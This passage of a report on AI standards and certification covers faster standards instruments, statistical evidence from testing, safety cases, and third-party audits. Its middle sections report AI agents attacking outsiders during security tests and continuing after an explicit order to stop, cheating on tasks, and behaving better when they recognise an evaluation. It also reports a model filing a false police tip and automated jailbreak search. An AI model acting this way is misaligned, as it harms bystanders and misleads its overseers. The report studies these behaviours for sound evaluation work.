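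The October 2025 measures mainly reduce consensus. The small drafting group reduces it while the text is being written, and skipping the formal vote removes the countries' chance to approve a corrected version. Skipping the vote can also leave technical errors in place, because outsiders report them during the enquiry. Under both measures, the Commission still has to assess whether a standard fits the law before citing it.

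### Faster instruments compared

A standards body or government that needs something sooner can use a different kind of document. The table compares the main choices, starting with a full harmonised standard.

| Instrument | Speed | Openness | Testability | Legal weight in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | 41 months from request to citation for EN 18286 | Public enquiry, but working documents are confidential | High if the clauses are measurable | Presumption of conformity once cited |
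| Technical specification | Usually months shorter | Committee members and national bodies, without a full public enquiry | Can be high, since it suits detailed test methods | No presumption |
| NIST zero draft | Months for the first text, then the normal procedure | Anyone can comment, and the text is free | Depends on the final standard | None |
| EU Code of Practice | A little over nine months | About 1,000 participants, and the text is free | Uneven | Can help to show compliance, but no presumption |
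| Stable core with test annexes | Years for the core, perhaps months for an annex | Depends on who maintains the annexes | High while the tests are current | The core can be cited, but new annexes may need a new decision |

Standards bodies publish a *technical specification* when a subject is still developing or full agreement is not yet possible. The responsible committee approves it without the full enquiry and reviews it within three years. ISO and IEC use this form for much of their work on testing AI. Their 42119 series includes parts on verification and validation, attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and judging the quality of text produced by a generative model.

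A technical specification suits test methods because laboratories can use a method for two or three years and report what went wrong before a committee turns it into a full standard. It has less consensus behind it than a full standard, but it provides technical experience sooner. In Europe, however, only a full European standard can become a harmonised standard, so a company that follows a technical specification still has to show that it meets the AI Act.

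### Zero drafts

NIST, the American measurement institute, started a pilot project on "zero drafts" in 2025. It collects ideas from the public, writes an early text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. The standards body can change any part of the text, which then goes through the usual comments and votes. The first subjects included documentation of datasets and models, and methods for testing and evaluating AI.

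Zero drafts shorten the part of the process that delayed JTC 21 most. A committee with many inexperienced members can criticise a decent draft much sooner than it can write one. People who cannot afford to join a committee can also comment before it settles the main choices.

In principle a zero draft gives up none of the three parts of rigour, because the normal procedure follows, but in practice the first text has a lot of influence. Members tend to argue about the clauses in front of them and may not notice what is missing, and a draft from a US agency will probably reflect American priorities. A European committee would also have to check it against the AI Act, which NIST has no duty to follow. Bodies from several regions could reduce the influence of any single draft by writing competing ones, though the committee would then need time to combine them.

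### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the clearest example of an instrument written quickly. Independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024, and published the final text on 10 July 2025. About 1,000 people took part, including developers, academics and representatives of civil society groups. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for the most capable models, which the AI Act describes as posing "systemic risk".

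The drafters could move quickly because they didn't need national bodies to agree. They collected comments on several public drafts and decided themselves what to change. Developers were free to reject the result. Meta refused to sign, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The Code's wording is harder to test than that of a good technical standard. Commitment 8 concerns who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Its first measure requires the company to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. An assessor can ask who holds each responsibility and check what authority they have. The third measure requires a healthy "risk culture", which is much harder to check. An assessor could survey staff or look for warnings that managers ignored, but two assessors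 might reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

In October 2026, over 15 months after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out how to interpret this one commitment. It found that the first measure most needed clarification, compared all three with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and provided a detailed checklist. Some of the time the drafters saved therefore went into interpretation later. This may still be worthwhile, since developers had a text to work with in the meantime and the interpretation could draw on experience.

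The Code was written without formal consensus or most of the usual technical validation, but it stayed close to the law because the Commission organised the process and assessed the result.

### Stable cores and replaceable tests

A standards body can also put requirements that change slowly and those that change quickly in separate documents. The core would contain lasting duties, such as keeping records, testing before each release and reporting failures. Annexes would contain the current test sets, attack methods and perhaps thresholds, and a smaller group would update them often. Bisconti and Galisai similarly want standards to require periodically updated collections of realistic threats.

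Updating technical details separately from a standard's main text has worked for encryption. The American standard FIPS 140-2, published in 2001, set security requirements for products that encrypt data. NIST kept the list of approved encryption methods in an annex and revised it repeatedly, while the main text remained in use for nearly two decades. Encryption is an easier case than AI, however, because experts largely agree on what makes an encryption method secure but agree much less on what makes a recruitment tool fair.

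EU law makes frequent updates to standards awkward. The presumption of conformity applies to the edition that the Commission has assessed and cited. If a committee replaced a test annex every three months, the Commission would have to assess four new versions a year, or companies would get the presumption for following an outdated one. The Commission could instead cite a core standard that requires companies to use the latest tests from a named body. But that body could then change what companies have to do in practice without a vote or a new legal decision.

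A reasonable compromise would let the maintaining body replace test questions and add new attacks, but leave the thresholds and the choice of properties to the full committee or the Commission. The body would have to try each new test on several products, publish the reasons for the change and give companies a few months to adapt. It should also keep some questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, and let independent laboratories see them to check that they are fair. With an update every three months, less than one of METR's doubling periods would pass between versions.

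## What evidence could show that an AI system is safe enough?

Even a test with fresh, secret questions covers only a small share of the situations an AI system will encounter, so someone has to judge how much a good result proves. Statistical methods can answer this clearly in the simplest case, where the system completes a long series of trials without a failure.

### How many clean trials are enough?

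Suppose that a system fails in a fixed share *p* of cases and that no trial affects another. The chance that one trial is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that *n* trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean record became surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and:

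p ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But if it were above 3/n, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

About 30,000 trials without a failure support the claim that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. At a million uses a day, that rate still allows 100 failures a day. Few people would mind 100 misspelt names in transcripts, but 100 dangerous medical recommendations a day would be a disaster. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to support a claim of at most one failure a day.

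A single failure weakens the claim by raising the bound from 3/n to about 4.74/n. The testers now have to count the chance of seeing one failure as well as none, which for large n means solving e^(−np) × (1 + np) = 0.05, and this gives np ≈ 4.74.

| Failures in 30,000 trials | Upper bound per 10,000 uses | Failures a day at a million uses | Trials needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
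| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 158 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 210 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 350 | 105,000 |

A developer who finds one failure may want to repair the fault and keep the other 29,999 results. Strictly speaking, the repaired system is a new one, so its test count starts at zero. The developer can argue that the repair left everything else unchanged, but that engineering claim needs its own evidence.

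Running this many trials is practical for a program that sorts CVs in a second, but much harder for AI agents. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on recent AI agent incidents, describes test runs that each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Running 30,000 ten-hour trials one after another would take 34 years. A developer could run 1,000 at once and finish in under two weeks, but someone would still have to check what happened in each.

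The formula also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, 30,000 trials with no observed failures support a bound of 2 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Even large searches can miss failures. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three incidents in which a model had entered outsiders' systems without permission. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked.

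### Why the formula breaks down for AI

The rule of three works well when a factory tests light bulbs drawn at random from one day's production. AI systems meet almost none of the conditions that make the light bulb case simple.

People may use the system on cases unlike those in the test. For example, a recruitment tool might wrongly reject 2% of suitable applicants with an unbroken career and 20% of those who took several years off. If 5% of the test CVs have a career break, the tool's overall error rate in the test is 2.9%. For an employer that recruits many parents returning to work, with career breaks in 40% of applications, the rate would be 9.2%. More trials with the same mix of CVs would give a more precise estimate of the test error rate, but not of the rate this employer would see.

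Attackers create a different problem because they look for failures on purpose. If a system fails on one in 10,000 randomly chosen requests, a person who tries 10,000 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one that causes a failure, and can then reuse or sell it. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced a technique that automates this search and produces broadly applicable attacks on the best-defended systems. An average failure rate is therefore nearly useless for judging security. It is more informative to report how much skill, time and money a determined attacker needed to break the system, although a better attacker may later need less.

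Updates limit how long the evidence stays valid. A provider that releases a new version every month and wants to make the 1-in-10,000 claim for each would need 360,000 trials a year without a failure. An agent can also change while its model stays the same, for example when a customer connects it to a payment system.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which UK AISI calls *evaluation awareness*. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 30,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 3,000 tests show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. If it behaves well in those too, they support an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which is up to 1,000 failures a day at a million daily uses.

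There is some evidence that AI systems can behave better when told that their behaviour is being measured. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt models into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a statement that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The statement hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment covers one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

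Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness inside its models as well as in what they write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's auditors found evaluation awareness influencing a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for reporting how often awareness influenced a choice but giving little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, it changed the model's behaviour. A certifier needs that estimate to correct a test result for the effect of awareness.

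### UK AISI and Anthropic read the same drop differently

In October 2026, Anthropic, a leading developer, and UK AISI, a leading government tester, disagreed over this problem. The dispute began with UK AISI's cybersecurity tests in July. Models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and some took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations outside the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls the incident serious but reports no real-world harm.

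The testers had given the model internet access and turned off the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. The results are therefore evidence of the model's tendencies, but little evidence of how often the product would cause trouble for an ordinary customer.

Both organisations published follow-up investigations on 23 October. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) placed eight models in 100 simulated security exercises. Each exercise named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted how often a model tried to attack an outsider.

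| Model | Developer | Runs | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

When Anthropic replayed the original incident, its newer models started the unauthorised conduct in 0 to 13% of runs, compared with 83% for Mythos 5, according to *Safe, as They See It* by the consultant Brinsa (2026). Anthropic doubted that awareness of being tested explained the difference. It suggested that better training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

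Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI could not confidently credit better training for the lower rates of misconduct in Anthropic's models after Mythos 5, because those models may simply have become better at spotting the test. In only 2% of runs did Mythos 5 mention in its reasoning that its conduct might be being tested, while the later models did so much more often. The researchers did not claim that training had failed to help.

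The drop seems solid because it appeared in several sets of simulations, but its size varied widely between them. *Deviant Machines* reports that in an earlier Anthropic replication, based on other incidents, newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. A certificate's figure for how much safer the new models were would therefore depend heavily on which simulation it relied on.

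Research on other companies' models gives Anthropic's reading some support. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) found that Grok 4.7 described its surroundings as a simulation in three quarters of episodes, compared with one in 14 for Grok 4.6. Attackers could still fully exploit Grok 4.7 through the source of information it trusted most, so recognising a test evidently does not always make a model behave well. The experiment on Fable 5.2 points the other way, and it is more directly relevant because Fable 5.2 is an Anthropic model.

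Researchers could compare runs of the same model with and without signs of awareness. Suppose Opus 5.5 had shown no such signs in 60 of its 300 runs. All 60 would have been clean, so the rule of three would put its rate in those runs below about 5%, far from the 60% of Mythos 5. But models can detect a test without mentioning it in their output. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered in 45% of cases that it was a test of conduct, although the question may have prompted some of those answers.

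A certifier deciding whether to approve the next model should be as cautious as UK AISI. It could record the rate, the test conditions and that the explanation is unresolved, and ask the developer to measure the effect of awareness before claiming an improvement. Brinsa quotes Anthropic's admission about the earlier incidents that "our pre-release auditing did not warn us."

### What a zero can hide

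The systems with no failures in the table may be less safe than their records suggest. By the rule of three, no failures in 300 runs gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the true failure rate, and none in 500 gives 0.6%. Mythos 5.1's observed rate of 0.3% corresponds to one failure in 300 runs, which gives an upper bound of 1.6%.

Even those bounds assume that the runs were independent, but the researchers repeated the same 100 scenarios between two and five times. If a model always acts the same way in a given scenario, repeating it adds no evidence, and finding no failures in 100 scenarios only supports an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate.

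A model may also score zero because it was unable to misbehave. GPT-5.5 never tried to attack an outsider, but the main reason for holding back in its reasoning was a practical obstacle, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the action was harmful or outside its task. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might get past such obstacles, so a certifier should check why a model held back as well as its score.

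The length of a test matters too. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues think its rate could have been higher in longer runs.

Asking a model what it would do provides even weaker evidence. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the record of the original incident, which made it increasingly clear that the person affected was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. When questioned, Mythos 5 increasingly answered correctly that continuing would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued in every run. Even after the researchers added an explicit instruction to stop, it continued in three of 25 runs. Auditors can learn a lot from interviewing a company's staff, but interviewing this model would have badly misled them.

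Tests can also overstate the risk, because a model that thinks everything around it is fake may act more recklessly than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, which makes its 32% result hard to interpret. The researchers still advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 had said the same about real people.

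### A self-certified emotion reader

Attackers and test awareness matter little for a small program that classifies photographs, so it should be easier to certify. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried certifying such a program, which reads emotions from faces. It is part of RIOT, an art installation that uses a webcam to change a film according to whether the visitor looks angry, afraid, calm or surprised.

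The researchers used the AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. An earlier assessment had found shortcomings in the original software, which nobody maintained any longer. The team therefore rebuilt, tested and improved it, and assessed the new version for reliability and fairness.

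| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence in its answers | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not available | 69.8% and 66.2% |
| Largest gap between racial groups | Not available | 7.9 percentage points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not available | 45.6% |

The confidence figure revealed a fault that was not apparent from the documents. A program with no basis for choosing among four emotions would give each a probability of 25%, and the original program's confidence was barely higher than that even when it was right. Reviewers who saw only its accuracy could not have detected the fault. This is good evidence for testing the product as well as reading the paperwork.

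To fix the problems, the team added a third collection of photographs, labelled the images by gender, race and age, and trained a much larger network. It also used images altered to imitate poor lighting, blur, headscarves and caps. The improved version met the minimum accuracy of 60%, and the team judged the gaps between genders and racial groups acceptable. It concluded that the new version satisfied the catalogue on reliability and fairness.

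The software passed even though it misread more than half of the faces of people over 70. The researchers could not find more training photographs for that group and did not consider older people the installation's main audience. They acknowledge that this problem would have to be solved before the software was used elsewhere. Their decision is defensible for an art exhibition, but the same software, with the same overall score, would be a poor choice for a care home.

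The higher confidence may not be an improvement either. If 78.7% is the improved program's average confidence over all its answers, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by about ten percentage points. A user who trusts confident answers could be worse off with this program than with one that expresses uncertainty.

The study could not establish whether the system was safe overall, because the team did not have time to assess the other four parts of the catalogue, including some with the same medium level of risk. Autischer and colleagues also assessed their own work and could keep improving it until it passed, so the study does not show what an independent assessor would have concluded. The result also does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and filling it in does not replace the assessment that the Act requires.

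### A structured argument instead of a score

Since no single test can resolve every doubt, a developer can write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones, each with evidence and assumptions that a reviewer can challenge. For the recruitment tool, one claim might be that it treats groups of applicants equally well, and another that recruiters catch most of its mistakes.

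Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains an argument of this kind about *misalignment*, the tendency of a model to act against its developer's intentions. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as evaluation awareness being more common than Anthropic believes.

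This format helps a reviewer find the weak points. When Anthropic argued in April 2026 that the overall risk from its model Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models", the AI safety group Redwood Research pointed out that much of the argument depended on the premise that the company's assessment would probably have detected a seriously misaligned model. A reader who doubts the assessment therefore has good reason to doubt the conclusion, even if many results support it.

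The main weakness of a safety case is that a long argument can be persuasive but wrong. If a conclusion needs eight independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, there is only a 66% chance that all eight are true. A good safety case partly avoids this by including safeguards that would still work if another claim failed. Anthropic, for example, argues separately that misalignment it had missed would be somewhat likely to be contained.

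The developer also chooses the claims and knows what conclusion it wants before it starts writing. Anthropic's report includes a review by Claude, which deserves little weight because the argument is about whether models like Claude can be trusted. An independent reviewer needs access to the model and the underlying records, and developers currently decide largely for themselves how much access to give.

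### Certifying a model with its permissions and safeguards

An assistant that drafts an email for a person to check can do much less damage than one that sends the email itself. Brinsa argues that approval should therefore cover a documented combination of model, permitted actions and safeguards. A certificate might state that version 3 of an assistant may read a customer's account and propose refunds, that an employee must approve any refund, and that the software logs every step.

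Brinsa gives an example of what happens when nobody defines permissions carefully. Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, came across a police appeal about an unsolved killing and submitted a false tip. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached investigators.

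Stating the combination also makes test results easier to interpret. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) turned past incidents with AI agents into 108 repeatable tests and ran five models through them. In 30 of the tests, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies when the researchers recreated the incident. A customer who uses the same filter may find these results reassuring, but they do not show what the model would do without it.

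The main weakness is the number of combinations. Ten permissions that a customer can switch on or off produce 1,024 versions of a product, and testing each one 30,000 times would take nearly 31 million trials. A certifier could test the version with the most permissions and assume that the others are safer. This usually makes sense, but removing a permission can remove a protection, such as the ability to pass a difficult case to a person. And if customers can change the settings themselves, many will soon be using a version that nobody assessed.

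### Time limits

An expiry date on a certificate forces a new review even if nobody has reported a change. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates last three years, and certificates for biometric systems under the AI Act can last up to four. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release remains necessary, but that control should depend more on releasing a system in stages, monitoring it in use, handling incidents and repeatedly renewing its authorisation.

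Real use produces evidence much faster than laboratory testing. A service with a million uses a day reaches 30,000 uses in about 43 minutes. A regulator could allow a limited release, check the record and then permit a wider one. This also addresses the problem of unrepresentative tests, at least for the customers in the first stage.

But failures during a staged release harm real people, and the company has to notice them. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring of its models' records would probably have missed one of the earlier incidents, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

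The main weakness of time limits is that elapsed time is a poor guide to risk. One year is too long for an agent whose model changes every month, and needlessly short for an image classifier whose model and use don't change. Frequent renewals also cost money and can become a formality.

### Triggers for reassessment

A certificate can also list events that reopen it immediately. For an AI agent, sensible triggers would include:

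- a new model version, or training that changes the model's behaviour;
- a new permission, tool or type of user;
- the removal or weakening of a safeguard;
- a serious incident, including one involving a similar product;
- a newly published attack that works on the system;
- evidence that an assumption behind the original assessment was false.

The last trigger is easy to overlook because the product may not have changed. In the incidents Anthropic first disclosed in July 2026, the models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a partner's configuration error had left that access open. Brinsa argues that such a discovery should reopen an approval even if the developer has not changed the model.

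A small change to a system might need only a few targeted tests, while letting it spend money without human approval would justify a full assessment. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* found that current models still repeat many of the failures reported in past incidents, so certifiers could require a new version to pass tests based on those incidents before a customer installs it. Like other public tests, these would lose value once developers trained on them.

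Triggers depend on someone reporting the event, and the company that knows about it first may lose its certificate by reporting it. Vague wording makes it easier not to report, because a company can nearly always argue that a change was not "significant". Brinsa warns that flexible certification could become "a polite term for private negotiation". Certifiers can reduce this risk by publishing the triggers in advance, setting a deadline for reports and checking the company's update logs without notice. They would also need the power to suspend a certificate while they investigate, and the willingness to use it against a paying client.

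## Does third-party certification make products safer?

A certifier that is reluctant to fail paying clients will pass some systems it should reject, and each wrongful pass makes its certificates less useful to buyers. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, can quantify this effect.

Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 800 are sound. A certifier passes 95% of the sound systems, which makes 760, and 40% of the 200 unsound ones, which makes 80. A buyer who picks one of the 840 certified systems then has about a 90% chance of getting a sound one:

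P(sound | certified) = (0.95 × 0.80) / (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20) ≈ 0.90

Without certificates, the buyer would have had an 80% chance of getting a sound system. If the certifier passed only 10% of the unsound systems, the chance would rise to about 97%.

The answer also depends on who applies. The table shows the chance that a certified system is sound:

| Share of unsound systems that pass | If 80% of applicants are sound | If 50% of applicants are sound |
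|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 70% |
| 10% | 97% | 90% |

A strict certifier with poor applicants and a lenient one with good applicants can issue equally reliable certificates. Buyers rarely know how strict a certifier is or how good its applicants are, because someone would have to re-examine certified products independently to find out how many unsound ones had passed.

Even a reliable certificate may only help buyers find products that were already safe, without making any product safer. Safety improves only if buyers abandon uncertified products or makers fix faults to pass certification.

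### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

In the early 2000s, Microsoft, eBay and many smaller companies displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a private certifier of websites. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, used a sample of about half a million popular sites to check how trustworthy the seal's holders were. His data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a fresh email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and tested the site's downloads for spyware.

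Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a certificate should increase trust in a product only if sound products are more likely than unsound ones to hold it. Untrustworthy sites were more likely to have the TRUSTe seal (about 3.8 in every 1,000, compared with 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites), so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less for displaying it.

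Dubious websites had a lot to gain from looking respectable, so certification could attract the sites that least deserved it, a problem economists call *adverse selection*. The website certifier TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on applicants' self-descriptions. It reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It also received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and decided that none required a member to change anything.

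TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an early version appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one first had to change its policies, practices or website. Those claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, since certification may improve each applicant a little but attract worse-than-average applicants. SiteAdvisor also penalised sites for things TRUSTe's rules did not cover, such as sending too much email. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

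A stricter seal, BBBOnLine, seemed to do better. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaint record. Only three of the 287 holders in the sample were untrustworthy, but three is too few to establish that the seal's holders were safer than other sites. The stricter checks caused a backlog, and the programme later closed to new applicants.

### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

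The best evidence on third-party auditors comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain factories there have had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 of these plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

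- **Assignment:** the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- **Pay:** auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Plants under the old rules reported paying 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
- **Rechecks:** staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
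- **Bonuses:** in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also rechecked some plants under the old rules. About 56% of their readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported 85% as compliant. Many of the false readings were just inside the limit, where they looked plausible. For soot and other airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 19% of the rechecks.

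The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Assuming auditors never failed a compliant reading by mistake, about 66% of reported passes were true under the old rules and 92% under the new ones. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. But the share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, and those plants seem to have cleaned up the most without becoming compliant. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Accurate audits probably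 would have achieved less under a regulator that never punished anyone.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so nobody can tell from the trial how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses had an effect of their own. The researchers expected the changes to depend on one another. For example, a higher fee does little good if a plant can still dismiss an auditor who reports bad news.

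### Firms with and without ISO certificates

Management system certificates are closer to what most AI companies hold, but the evidence on them is weaker because no one assigned them at random. Well-run firms may be more likely to apply, and would have done well without a certificate.

David Levine and Michael Toffel tried to allow for this in *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) by comparing Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that did not. In a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies, the adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and wages grew faster. Injury rates among their workers fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

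*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, improved a facility's compliance with government regulations. By contrast, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members of Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that then had no outside audits or penalties, improved more slowly than non-members.

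These results suggest that outside audits of management can do some good. But none of the three studies measured whether customers received safer products. Matching also adjusts only for differences that researchers can see. A company with unusually careful managers might both seek a certificate and have fewer accidents, even if the auditor never found anything.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to perhaps 400,000 women around the world. For years it filled many of them with a cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures. British health authorities later estimated that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands.

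The implants had carried the CE mark, and PIP's notified body was the German certification body TÜV Rheinland, which assessed the company's quality system and reviewed design documents. It visited the factory eight times between November 1998 and January 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and the records that mentioned it before the auditors arrived. In that period TÜV Rheinland did not examine the company's business records or have finished implants tested. Comparing invoices with production figures might have revealed that PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

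PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt*, a German patient's case, the EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, and had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not comply. National law would decide whether patients could claim compensation. That June, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Elisabeth Schmitt's claim because it saw no sign that TÜV Rheinland had ignored such evidence. In another case in 2020, however, it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients.

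A French appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent in 2021, more than a decade after the implants left the market. Much the same conduct by one certifier therefore had different legal consequences in neighbouring countries.

PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, went to prison for fraud, and TÜV Rheinland has always argued that PIP deceived it too. That is a fair defence of its honesty, but the women who received PIP's breast implants needed a check that could catch a dishonest manufacturer. The EU's 2017 medical device law now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples. The AI Act requires periodic audits by notified bodies in the cases they handle, but does not require any to be unannounced.

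### New York City's bias audits

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory outside audits of AI. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), in force since July 2023, lets employers use an automated tool to select people for jobs or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. It also requires employers to publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. This is not strictly certification, because the law sets no standard that the tool must meet.

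The central measure is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with the audit law. The 2024 paper *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* points out that the law imposes no duties when an audit finds a disparity.

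Few employers at first published the audit reports and candidate notices required by New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing is exempt or failing to comply.

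Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits, since the city kept no central list and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. The audits had serious gaps:

- Employers could rely on data pooled from several companies, so an employer's published audit might include none of its own applicants.
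- About 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random.
- Of 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find a follow-up from 2024 for only 13.
- In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing.

Missing data can greatly change the impact ratio. In the earlier example, suppose the tool also assessed 20 people whose sex was unknown. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If the tool advanced them, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. Under a milder assumption, the figure was 28%.

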